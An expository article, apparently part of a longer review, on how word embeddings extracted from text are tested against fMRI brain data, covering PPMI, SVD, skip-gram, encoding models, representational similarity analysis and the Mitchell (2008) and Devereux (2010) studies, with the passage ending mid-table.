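# Language-model embeddings as stand-ins for human concepts: what fMRI studies show about extraction methods

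## Concepts, word vectors and brain scans

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from text by counting or predicting which words occur near which others, so words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Search engines, translation software and large language models use embeddings. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists also use them to study the mind. Volunteers think about the meaning of a word such as *celery* or *airplane* while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across their brains. The researchers then test whether the word's embedding predicts the recorded activity. Tom Mitchell and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2008, using 60 nouns, and later studies followed its design.

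In this research, a concept is what a person knows about a kind of thing. Someone's concept of a camel includes its hump, the desert and perhaps its smell. An embedding of *camel* is a vector derived from text alone. Its content depends on the extraction method, the procedure that produces the vector from a body of text (a corpus) or a trained language model. Whether the vector can stand in for the concept depends on what the vector is used for.

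An embedding is a *predictive proxy* for a concept, the least demanding kind, if its numbers can be used to predict how people, or their brains, respond to that concept. A postcode is a predictive proxy for income in this sense, though it doesn't resemble money. Embeddings are a *structural proxy* if they meet the stricter requirement of placing concepts in the same pattern of similarities as people do, with camels nearer to horses than to hammers. A *content proxy* would carry the same information as the human concept, in the same form. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) similarly distinguish between the information a brain region contains and the format in which it appears there.

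Predicting brain activity from a word's embedding is weak evidence that the embedding can stand in for a human concept. A few numbers in a long vector may be enough for good predictions, whatever the rest contains. Two systems can also represent camels as similar to horses for different reasons, one because of how the animals look and the other because writers mention both near *ride*. In their review *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) accept successful prediction as a sign that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing. For claims about mechanism, they also ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence.

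### What concepts might consist of

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from an old dispute about what concepts are. Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, distinguish three accounts. On the *taxonomic* account, a concept is a symbol in a hierarchy of categories, in which a Gala apple is an apple, an apple is a fruit, and a fruit is a food. On the *experiential* account, a concept is a condensed record of perception, action and emotion, so the concept of an apple includes its colour, its taste and the hand and mouth movements used to eat it. On the *distributional* account, the brain tracks which words occur together, so part of what a person knows about birthdays is that the word appears near *cake*, *party* and *old*. An example from the Medical College of Wisconsin's *The Stuff of Thought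 is the Stuff of Experience* shows how the three accounts differ. A plate is in the same category as a spatula, since both are kitchenware, but it is more like a frisbee to the senses, and in text the word *plate* is more closely associated with *table* than with *spatula* or *frisbee*.

Most words separate the three accounts less clearly. Things in the same category tend to look alike, and people write about similar things in similar ways, so the accounts predict strongly correlated similarities between concepts. Fernandino and colleagues argue that this is why earlier evidence could not decide between the accounts. Experimenters therefore represent each account with a model and compare the models on the same brain data. The taxonomic account is usually represented by WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, the distributional account by embeddings, and the experiential account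 by human ratings of how much a concept involves colour, sound, touch, fear and so on. A good result for embeddings would still not establish the distributional account, because regularities in language may themselves reflect categories or bodily experience, as Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*.

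### From text to vectors

Embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate this *distributional hypothesis* with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who reads about ongchoi sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard described the same way, will correctly guess from the text alone that ongchoi is a leafy green.

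The simplest extraction method is to count how often each context word occurs within, say, four places of each target word in a corpus. The counts form a table with one row per target word and one column per context word, and each row is a vector. Researchers usually compare two rows by the cosine of the angle between them, which they calculate by multiplying the rows entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that the two words have no context words in common. In an example by Jurafsky and Martin, which uses Wikipedia counts for just three context words (*pie*, *data* and *computer*), the cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

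Raw counts have a weakness, which is that common words co-occur with everything. The usual remedy is *positive pointwise mutual information* (PPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PPMI(w, c) = max( log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ], 0 )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all co-occurrences that involve target word w and context word c together, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares that involve each of them at all. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, has a small example with 11,716 co-occurrences in total. *Information* accounts for 7,703 of them and *data* for 5,673, so chance alone would bring the two together about 3,730 times. They actually co-occur 3,982 times, which is 1.07 times as often, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.07 is about 0.09. Other pairs from the same table come out very differently:

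| Word pair | Times together | Expected by chance | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| information, data | 3,982 | 3,730 | 0.09 |
| cherry, pie | 442 | 21 | 4.38 |
| strawberry, sugar | 19 | 0.4 | 5.51 |
| cherry, computer | 2 | 207 | 0 |

*Cherry* and *pie* score higher than *information* and *data*, although they occur together only a ninth as often. PPMI replaces the negative score for *cherry* and *computer*, −6.7, with zero because negative scores are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous. The measure is known to favour rare events, and the highest score in the table comes from only 19 occurrences. In *Selecting Corpus-Semantic Models for Neurolinguistic Decoding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) counter this bias by dropping co-occurrences that fall below a minimum count.

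A full table has far too many columns to use with brain data. Murphy and colleagues collected statistics for 40,000 words and ended up with between half a million and tens of millions of columns, depending on what they counted. They shrank the table with *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which rewrites a table M as a product of three matrices, M = USVᵀ, and orders the directions by how much the rows vary along them, starting with the largest. Keeping only the first k directions, in their case 300 or 1,000, gives each word a vector of k numbers, its row in US. SVD merges columns with similar entries, so a word that often occurs near *car* and a word that often occurs near *automobile* get similar vectors. The original columns have names, such as *sugar*, but each SVD direction blends thousands of them, so nobody can say exactly what it measures.

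*Skip-gram*, the best-known method in the software package word2vec, reaches short vectors without building the table. It starts from random vectors and trains them on a guessing game. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", *jam* is a real neighbour of *apricot*; *Tolstoy*, which the program draws at random from the vocabulary, is not. The program computes the probability that a candidate c is a real neighbour of w as

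P(real | w, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

where c · w is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries. After each guess it adjusts the vectors a little, moving *apricot* towards *jam* and away from *Tolstoy*. Once it has worked through the corpus, the researchers throw the game away and keep the vectors.

Counting which words occur together and training a model to guess neighbouring words produce nearly the same result. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram, a guessing method, implicitly factorises a table of pointwise mutual information. In the notation of *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024), the product of a word's vector and a context word's vector approximates their pointwise mutual information minus log n, where n is the number of random words per real neighbour. The classic extraction methods therefore differ less than their names suggest, and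 it is not too surprising when brain data fail to distinguish them.

Seemingly minor settings can matter as much as the algorithm. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a context window of two words on either side, its nearest neighbours are other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five, they are *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*. Widening the window shifts the neighbours from things of the same kind to things from the same story, and a human concept presumably involves both.

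Vectors from SVD, skip-gram and GloVe (a related method that works from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities) are *static embeddings*. Each word has one vector, so the rodent and the computer accessory share the vector for *mouse*. *Contextual embeddings* come from inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day language models. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. A model such as BERT uses tokens on both sides, while models that generate text from left to right use only earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. The hidden state for *mouse* is therefore different beside *cheese* than beside *keyboard*. Because the concept no longer has one obvious vector, a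 researcher has to choose the layer, the surrounding text and a way of combining the vectors of a word split into several tokens. These choices are all part of the extraction method.

### Why researchers wanted brain data

Before brain scans came into use, researchers checked their vectors against what people say. *Property norms* are lists of features that volunteers name when asked to describe a concept, which makes them a natural answer key for programs that extract features from text. Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen (2010), in *Using fMRI activation to conceptual stimuli to evaluate methods*, describe several problems with this key. People report that camels have humps but not that camels have hearts, although they know it, so a program that extracts *heart* from a corpus gets no credit. The norms also never include knowledge that people cannot put into words. The compilers of the norms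 merge "is almost extinct" and "is an endangered species" into one label, "is endangered", so a program that finds the right fact about whales in other words is marked wrong. Adding synonyms to the key helps only in part, since people vary their wording in other ways too.

Similarity ratings avoid the wording problem. In SimLex-999, a widely used set, people rate the similarity of word pairs from 0 to 10. *Vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3. A researcher can check whether the cosines between embeddings rise and fall with these ratings. But a rating reduces everything two concepts have in common to one number, so if the vectors for *muscle* and *bone* are too close together, the researcher can't tell from the rating which aspect of meaning is wrong.

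Devereux and colleagues expected fMRI to do better on both counts, because a brain image has thousands of values where a rating has one, and participants don't have to put what they know into words. The argument is good for the wording problem, but weaker for the tendency to list distinctive properties, such as a camel's hump, and leave out shared ones, such as its heart. In the 60-noun experiment, volunteers had to think of properties of each object, and a person silently listing a camel's properties will probably also think of the hump first.

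### What the scanner measures

fMRI does not record the firing of neurons. Active neurons consume oxygen, and the body responds by sending more fresh blood than they need, so the local share of oxygen-poor blood falls. Oxygen-poor and oxygen-rich blood have different magnetic properties, and the scanner picks up the change. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as a composite of blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, it mainly reflects the input that groups of neurons receive, and not the output that they send on.

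The fMRI signal is slow, peaking 3 to 6 seconds after neurons fire according to *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, and 6 to 8 seconds according to Zhang and colleagues. A person recognises a written word in a fraction of a second, so recognition, meaning, associations and later thoughts blur into one response. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measure the electric and magnetic fields of neurons from outside the skull, can track events to the millisecond but locate them less precisely. Researchers therefore accept the slowness of fMRI when they want to know where and in what pattern the brain responds to a concept.

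fMRI scans record a signal in *voxels*, small blocks of brain tissue. In the 60-noun data, a voxel measures 3 by 3 by 6 millimetres, and each volunteer has about 20,000 of them in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The signal also varies with heartbeat, breathing and attention, and the same word never produces quite the same image twice. Mitchell's group therefore showed each noun six times and averaged the six images into one. A session yields 60 noisy images of about 20,000 values each, and researchers have to test whether some word vectors fit them better than others.

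### Regression and similarity analysis

One approach is an *encoding model*, which predicts the activity of each voxel from the numbers in a word's embedding. Murphy and colleagues explain it with a toy example in which each vector has only three entries: animate, big and moving. The training words are *cat*, *phone*, *elephant* and *skateboard*. A regression uses the brain's responses to these words to estimate how strongly each entry affects a given voxel. Suppose the weights for one voxel are 0.5 for animate, 0.2 for big and 0.1 for moving. A car is not animate, but it is big and it moves. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, the prediction for *car* is −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2, slightly below the voxel's average. Repeating this for every voxel gives a predicted brain image for *car*, even though it was not a training word and no training word had the same combination of properties.

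Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, often more than there are words in the experiment. Ordinary regression then has endlessly many solutions that fit the training words perfectly, noise included. *Ridge regression* deals with this by penalising large weights. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, give the solution for one voxel. With slightly different letters it reads

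p = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀb

where X is the table of embeddings with one row per training word, b holds the voxel's responses to those words, I is the identity matrix and p holds the weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero the formula is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. To predict new words, the researcher multiplies their embeddings by p, and the usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

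Because the regression can turn any entry of the embedding up or down, a high score is evidence for a predictive proxy and not much more. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) allows no such adjustment. The researcher takes the brain images for every pair of words, computes how dissimilar they are (commonly 1 minus their correlation), does the same for the embeddings, and compares the two lists of dissimilarities. Three words are enough to show how it works. The values here are invented:

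| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate, frisbee | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| plate, spatula | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| spatula, frisbee | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks the three pairs in the same order as the brain data, so their rank correlation is 1, even though none of the values match. Model B groups the kitchenware together and swaps the top two pairs, so its rank correlation is 0.5. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because nobody knows whether distances between fMRI patterns grow in proportion to distances between the underlying patterns of neural activity. A real study has many more pairs to rank, since 300 words make 44,850 pairs.

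RSA gives direct evidence about whether embeddings are a structural proxy, and its results can disagree with those of regression. If only a small part of an embedding carries the information that matters to the brain, ridge regression can find that part and give it more weight, while in RSA the rest of the embedding obscures it. The same vectors can therefore have a low RSA score and a high encoding score. Neither method directly tests whether embeddings are a content proxy. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in a brain region "a very low bar" for a model, because many different models will do so. They want researchers to compare several models on the same data.

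### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.3 would be poor if the scanner's data were perfect, but the data are so noisy that even a perfect model would score well below 1. The *noise ceiling* is the score that the true model would reach given the noise in the test data. A common way to estimate it is to split the repetitions of each word into two halves and correlate a voxel's responses in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is 0.4, a standard correction for each half having only half the measurements, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.57 for the full data. Because a perfect prediction has no noise of its own, its expected correlation with the data is the square root of the reliability, about 0.76. A model that scores 0.3 has therefore reached about 40% of the noise ceiling.

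For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate a range for the best fit any model could achieve given the noise in the data. They get the upper bound by correlating each person's dissimilarities with the average of the whole group, which slightly overestimates the fit because the average includes that person. They get the lower bound by using the average of everyone else instead. If the best model falls below this range, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches the range but the range is low, they need better data.

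Data quality can shape results more than anything about the concepts. Swiderski and colleagues scanned eight healthy adults and six people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke, and tried to identify which of 57 pictured objects each person was thinking about. Across the 14 participants, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reliability of each person's scans. Many studies divide a model's score by the ceiling to make scores comparable despite such differences. However, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues note that the usual ceiling assumes unlimited training data, so even the true model would fall short of it with a realistic number of words. The ceiling also counts every response that repeats reliably, including responses unrelated to meaning, such as the visual response to the shape of a pictured harp. Swiderski and colleagues used an image-recognition network to remove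 this visual component before testing their models. Where researchers leave it in, a vector can score closer to the ceiling just by encoding what objects look like.

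## Mitchell and colleagues, 2008: predicting brain images of 60 nouns from 25 verbs

Earlier brain-imaging studies of meaning had mostly catalogued which patterns of activity went with which categories, such as tools or buildings. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict the pattern for a noun using a model that had not been trained on scans of that noun. They assumed that the features that distinguish the meanings of nouns are reflected in how people use those nouns in text, and that the brain image for a noun is a weighted sum of contributions from its features. They called the second assumption debatable, but linear models were already common in fMRI research.

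### The scans

Nine right-handed adults aged 18 to 32 looked at 60 nouns, five from each of 12 categories: animals, insects, vegetables, body parts, buildings, building parts, vehicles, furniture, clothing, tools, kitchen items, and other man-made objects such as bells and keys. Each noun appeared for three seconds as a line drawing with a text label, followed by a seven-second pause. Participants were asked to think actively about the object's properties. They went through the whole set six times in random order, which took an hour.

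The scanner produced one image per second. To allow for the delay in the BOLD signal, Mitchell's team averaged four images taken from four seconds after each noun appeared, according to Anderson, Bruni and colleagues (2013) in *Of words, eyes and brains*. The team then averaged over each noun's six presentations and subtracted the mean image of all 60 nouns. The subtraction removes whatever all the trials had in common, such as the response to something appearing on a screen. The resulting image for *celery* shows how the response to celery differed from the average response.

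### The 25 verbs

Each noun's vector has 25 entries, one per verb. Six of the verbs are about perception (*see, hear, listen, smell, taste, touch*), nine about doing something to an object (*break, clean, fill, lift, manipulate, open, push, rub, wear*) and seven about movement or position (*approach, drive, enter, move, near, ride, run*). The other three are *eat*, *fear* and *say*. Mitchell and colleagues picked the verbs by hand, because other researchers had conjectured that sensory and motor features are central to how the brain represents objects. The vectors form a very small co-occurrence table with no PPMI or SVD applied, so each column corresponds to a single verb, unlike the directions that SVD produces.

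The counts come from a trillion words of web text. Akama, Miyake and colleagues (2015), in *Using Graph Components Derived from an Associative Concept Dictionary*, identify the corpus as the Google Web 1T 5-gram Collection, which lists how often strings of up to five words occur. Mitchell and colleagues counted how often each noun occurred with three forms of each verb, such as *taste*, *tastes* and *tasted*. They left out *saw* as a form of *see* because it is also one of the 60 nouns.

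Finally, they scaled each vector to a length of 1, so that common nouns don't get larger entries just for being common. The largest entries for *celery* are 0.84 for *eat*, 0.35 for *taste* and 0.32 for *fill*. The squares of all 25 entries add up to 1, and these three contribute 0.93 of that. The vector therefore represents celery almost entirely as something people eat, taste, and fill or fill things with.

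### From verbs to voxels

The model is an encoding model of the kind described above. Its prediction for voxel v and noun w is

y_v(w) = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

where f_i(w) is the noun's entry for verb i, and c_vi is a weight for how strongly that verb affects the voxel. For *celery*, the prediction is 0.84 times the voxel's weight for *eat*, plus 0.35 times its weight for *taste*, plus 0.32 times its weight for *fill*, plus small contributions from the other 22 verbs. Multiple regression estimates the weights from the training nouns, separately for each participant. With 58 training nouns and only 25 weights per voxel, the regression doesn't face the endless choice of perfect solutions that comes with longer vectors.

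Most of the roughly 20,000 voxels carry little information about the nouns, so Mitchell and colleagues compared predicted and observed images on only 500 of them, chosen by *stability*. A voxel has one list of responses to the nouns for each of the six presentations, and its stability is the average correlation over the 15 possible pairs of lists. A voxel that responds strongly to *celery* and weakly to *hammer* every time gets a high score, and one that fluctuates at random gets a score near zero. Bullinaria and Levy (2013), in *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity*, report a mean of only 0.15 for the most stable voxels. Akama (2018), in *Individual typological differences in a neurally distributed semantic processing system*, explains that the calculation used only the 58 training nouns, so the two test nouns could not influence which voxels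 were chosen.

A voxel can be stable without responding to meaning. Participants saw the same drawing of a barn all six times, so a voxel that responds to straight lines would be very stable. Akama reanalysed the published data and found that most of the first participant's informative voxels were in visual areas of the temporal and occipital lobes. This was one of the participants whose images the model predicted best.

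### The leave-two-out test

The researchers trained the model on 58 nouns and had it predict images for the remaining two, say *celery* and *airplane*. They then had two predicted and two observed images, and the model had to pair them up correctly. The test measures similarity by the cosine over the 500 selected voxels. The cosines in this example are invented:

| | Observed *celery* | Observed *airplane* |
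|---|---|---|
| Predicted *celery* | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Predicted *airplane* | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The match score, for the correct pairing, is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The mismatch score, for the swapped pairing, is 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38. The match score is higher, so the model gets this pair right. The researchers retrained the model and repeated the test for each of the 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs of nouns. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

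The rule is rather generous. In the example, the predicted image for *airplane* is more similar to the observed image for *celery* (0.28) than to its own (0.25), but the pair still counts as correct because the prediction for *celery* is good. Bullinaria and Levy therefore prefer to score each prediction separately, which would make this pair half right. When they reran the 25-verb model with a slightly different regression, it scored 0.79 by the original rule and 0.72 by the stricter one. Accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

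Chance is 0.50, but a participant's score must reach 0.62 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Mitchell and colleagues found this threshold by running the test on randomly generated models. If the 1,770 pairs were independent, about 0.52 would be enough, but every noun occurs in 59 of them, so one unusually noisy image can cause errors in many pairs.

### What the model got right

The model scored well above the threshold for all nine participants. The table also has the results of three harder tests:

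| Test | Mean | Lowest and highest participant |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,770 pairs | 0.77 | 0.68, 0.85 |
| Both nouns from categories absent in training | 0.70 | 0.64, 0.78 |
| Both nouns from the same category | 0.62 | 0.52, 0.77 |
| Rank of the right word among 1,001 candidates | 0.72 | 0.63, 0.79 |

Some of the difference in accuracy between participants is probably noise. The model did worse for people who moved their heads more, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and estimated movement.

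In the second test, the researchers removed the categories of both test nouns from the training set, so the model had to distinguish *celery* from *airplane* without training on any vegetables or vehicles. Its mean accuracy of 0.70 is good evidence that it had learned more than one typical image per category. However, some of the categories are similar, so a model trained without any tools can still learn a good deal about hammers from knives and spoons.

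The model was much less accurate when the two nouns came from the same category, such as *celery* and *corn*. Only three of the nine participants reached 0.62 on these pairs, the threshold for the full test. Just 120 of the 1,770 pairs are of this kind, so getting all of them right would have raised the overall mean only from 0.77 to about 0.80. The score of 0.77 therefore mostly measures how well the model distinguishes between categories, such as vegetables and vehicles. Bullinaria and Levy later found that random vectors do about as well on pairs from different categories, provided that nouns in the same category get similar vectors.

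The last test was closer to reading a word off a brain scan. After training on 59 nouns, the model received the observed image for the 60th and 1,001 candidate words, made up of the right noun and 1,000 frequent words from the corpus. It predicted an image for each candidate and ranked the candidates by how well the predicted image fitted the observed one. On average, the right noun ranked above 72% of the list, or around 280th place, which is well above the 50% expected by chance but far from identifying the word.

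### Do the verbs have to be sensory?

To test whether their choice of verbs mattered, Mitchell and colleagues tried 115 other sets of 25 words. They drew these at random from the 5,000 most frequent words in the corpus, leaving out the 60 nouns and the 500 most frequent words, many of which, such as *the* and *have*, carry little specific meaning. The random sets scored 0.60 on average and ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the hand-picked verbs.

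The researchers also mapped each verb's weights across the brain and called the resulting image the verb's *signature*. The signature of *eat* was strong in the opercular cortex, part of which others have linked to taste. The signature of *run* was strong in a part of the superior temporal sulcus that seems to help people perceive moving bodies, and the signature of *push* was strong in the right postcentral gyrus, which the researchers associate with planning movements. Each of these signatures showed a similar pattern when averaged over all nine participants.

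Mitchell and colleagues inferred that the brain's representations of concrete nouns are partly grounded in sensory and motor features, because the 25 verbs predicted the brain images better than the random sets did. But the verbs' signatures also included frontal regions with no direct sensory or motor role, so they concluded that much more than sensory-motor cortex is involved. They made no claim about mechanism and wrote that the field remained "far from a causal theory" of how the brain builds such representations.

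The comparison with random words supports the sensory-motor inference less strongly than the gap of 0.17 suggests. The 25 verbs are about perception and action, but they are also more relevant to the nouns than the random words are. The researchers chose the verbs by intuition about which actions and perceptions apply to physical objects, according to a later study from the same laboratory, *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* (Just, Cherkassky and colleagues, 2010). Many of the 5,000 most frequent words presumably have little to do with celery or chisels. A tougher comparison would use equally well-chosen words that aren't sensory, perhaps *farm*, *kitchen*, *garage* and *wardrobe*. If those words also scored 0.77, the verbs' success would be due to how well they sort objects into kinds.

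The signatures are suggestive but leave a lot of room for interpretation. In the first participant, *touch* also had a strong signature in the right postcentral gyrus, and for this verb the researchers describe the region as somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Both descriptions are defensible, but with 25 verbs, several regions per signature and more than one function per region, some verbs are likely to match a region well anyway.

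### Pictures, property lists and concrete nouns

The participants saw a drawing with each word, so the model may have been predicting responses to the drawing. A vector made from text can do this without containing any visual information, because things of the same kind tend to look alike. For example, drawings of buildings have straight edges and windows, and drawings of animals have legs and curves.

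Just and colleagues scanned 11 new people with the same 60 nouns, shown only as printed words. The 25-verb model scored 0.67, down from 0.77. The missing drawings may explain the drop, but the later study also had different participants and used 80 voxels instead of 500. A model that used the length of the printed word, plus people's ratings of how strongly each noun relates to eating, shelter and handling, reached 0.80 on the same scans. Word length is not part of a noun's meaning, but it helps because long words look different from short ones, so removing the drawings did not fully remove the problem of visual responses.

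Anderson and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to the original brain images for 51 of the 60 nouns, grouped into 11 categories. Vectors computed from photographs of the objects had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the similarities between categories in the brain data. Ordinary text vectors, which counted words up to two places away, reached 0.44. The 25-verb vectors reached only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The 25 verbs are thus a decent predictive proxy for these concepts but a poor structural one. The regression can reweight the verbs, which the similarity analysis does not allow.

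The task may have mattered as much as the drawings. In their follow-up, Just and colleagues had participants list properties of each noun before the scan, so that they would think of the same ones all six times the noun appeared. For *castle*, a participant might choose *cold*, *knights* and *stone*. Rehearsing properties makes the brain images more consistent, but the images then reflect a deliberate effort to recall how an object looks, feels or tastes. Akama argues that the 2008 experiment was sensitive to sensory and motor content for reasons including the drawings, the concrete nouns and a task that let participants simulate perceiving the object. Taste-related activity for *celery* might be absent when a person just reads the word in a shopping list.

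The 60 nouns are also a poor sample of concepts in general. They all name things people can see, most of which can be touched or used. Just and colleagues note that the set lacks abstract nouns such as *kindness*, words for people such as *sibling* or *attorney*, and words for substances such as *milk* and *sand*. Verbs like *push*, *lift* and *wear* suit hammers and coats, but it is hard to see what they would contribute to a vector for *innocence*.

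Mitchell and colleagues put the scans online, so other researchers could test their own vectors on them without a scanner. Akama and colleagues, for instance, replaced the verb counts with distances in a network of words that people associate with one another. In 2010, Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen used the same scans to compare four extraction methods.

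## Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen, 2010: four extraction methods compared

The 2008 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues compared 25 hand-picked verbs with random words, so it did not show whether other ways of turning text into vectors would work as well or better. Two years later, Devereux and colleagues took up that question, keeping its scans, regression and leave-two-out test and changing only the vectors for the 60 nouns. They were building a program that extracts features of concepts from text, and they hoped to use the scans to judge its output.

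Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen changed the 2008 procedure in two small ways. They measured the similarity between images by correlation instead of cosine, because this gave slightly higher accuracies for every method. They also chose the 500 most stable voxels using all 60 nouns, not just the 58 training nouns. Both changes apply equally to all four methods, so they shouldn't favour any one. However, the four methods did not all use the same corpus.

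### The 25 verbs and the SVD model

For the first method, Devereux and colleagues reused the published counts of how often each noun occurs with the 25 verbs in a trillion words of web text. For the other three, they used the British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of 100 million words of British English from 1960 to 1993, 90% of it written.

The second method starts as an ordinary SVD model. Its table has a row for each of the 60 nouns and about 10,000 other frequent words, and a column for each of 5,000 frequent content words. Each cell counts the sentences in which the two words occur together. SVD then reduces the table to 150 columns. Many researchers would use a noun's 150 numbers as its embedding. Devereux and colleagues instead found the 200 words whose vectors had the highest cosine with the noun's and treated them as its features, which gave them the same kind of feature list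 that their own program produces. The "SVD" result is therefore about lists of neighbouring words, and an ordinary SVD embedding might have scored differently.

### Triples such as "swan have neck"

The third method is the researchers' own. *Acquiring Human-like Feature-Based Conceptual Representations from Corpora* (Kelly, Devereux and Korhonen, 2010) describes how it extracts *triples* of a concept, a relation and a feature, such as *swan have neck* or *swan be white*. A parser first analyses the grammar of every sentence that contains the concept, including which noun is the object of which verb. The program then follows the grammatical links outwards from the concept and checks them against 15 hand-written rules. From "There are also aprons that will cover the sleeves", one rule extracts *apron cover sleeve*, because *sleeve* is a noun and the direct object of the verb *cover*.

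Such rules involve a trade-off between missing valid relations and extracting false ones. If this rule also required a relative clause ("aprons that..."), the program would miss "the apron covered the sleeves". If it didn't require a direct object, the program would extract *apron be steel* from "the apron hooks were steel". Some rules supply a relation that the sentence leaves implicit. Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Automatic extraction of property norm-like data from large text corpora* (2013), develops the method further and gives the example of extracting *tiger has tail* from "the tiger's tail was long".

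The program counts how often it extracts each triple and keeps the 200 most frequent per noun. Frequency is a rough guide to quality. For example, one of the triples for *tiger* is *tiger have squadron*, because a Royal Air Force squadron is called the Tigers.

The fourth method uses property norms to push such triples down the list. Kelly and colleagues took a published collection in which volunteers had listed the properties of 541 concepts. They sorted the concepts into 50 clusters, such as clothing or fruit and vegetables, and the features into another 50, such as materials or plant parts. From the norms they then calculated P(F | C), the probability that a feature belongs to cluster F if the concept belongs to cluster C. With one of the three clustering methods they tried, some of the values were:

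| Concept cluster | Plant parts | Materials | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Clothing | 0.037 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Musical instruments | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

The new weight of a triple is its count multiplied by this probability. Suppose the program links *blouse* and *apple* to *cotton* 20 times each. The triple for *blouse* gets a weight of 20 × 0.148 = 2.96, while the one for *apple* gets 20 × 0.006 = 0.12 and drops down the list.

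Kelly and colleagues checked the output against the ten most common features of 44 concepts in property norms, allowing synonyms. Using the BNC, the 20 most frequent triples per concept included 17% of these features before reweighting and 39% after it. The 200 neighbours from the SVD model included only 26%. The 39% overstates performance because the probabilities used for reweighting came from the same norms as the answers, and Kelly and colleagues say they used these norms to establish an upper bound. Even after reweighting, the list for *screwdriver* includes *be sonic*, presumably because of the television series *Doctor Who*.

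### Compressing the lists to 25 numbers

Across all 60 nouns, the lists contain thousands of different features. A regression trained on 58 nouns can't estimate thousands of weights per voxel without a penalty of the kind used in ridge regression, and Devereux and colleagues wanted to keep the 2008 procedure. They also wanted each method to have the same number of weights, so that none could fit the brain images better just by having more. The verb model has 25, so they reduced the other three to 25 with *principal components analysis* (PCA), which works much like SVD. A noun's positions along the first 25 directions, or components, become its vector.

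| Method | Corpus | Features before PCA | Variance kept | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 verbs | Web, 1 trillion words | 25 | No PCA | Choice of verbs |
| SVD | BNC, 100 million words | 3,061 | 77.7% | None for particular concepts |
| Triples | BNC, 100 million words | 5,525 | 63.0% | 15 rules |
| Reweighted triples | BNC, 100 million words | 6,567 | 71.5% | 15 rules and property norms |

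Sixty points can differ along at most 59 independent directions, however many columns the table has. PCA therefore kept 25 of at most 59 directions, a less drastic compression than the drop from 6,567 columns to 25 suggests.

The leading components mostly separate categories. On the first component of the reweighted triples, the five highest-scoring nouns are *horse*, *cat*, *cow*, *dog* and *beetle*, and the five lowest-scoring are *knife*, *door*, *hammer*, *saw* and *chisel*. For the SVD model, the top five are *coat*, *skirt*, *shirt*, *pants* and *dress*.

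### Similar averages, different participants

The table shows the share of the 1,770 noun pairs that each method matched correctly for each participant:

| Participant | 25 verbs | SVD | Triples | Reweighted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
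| 6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
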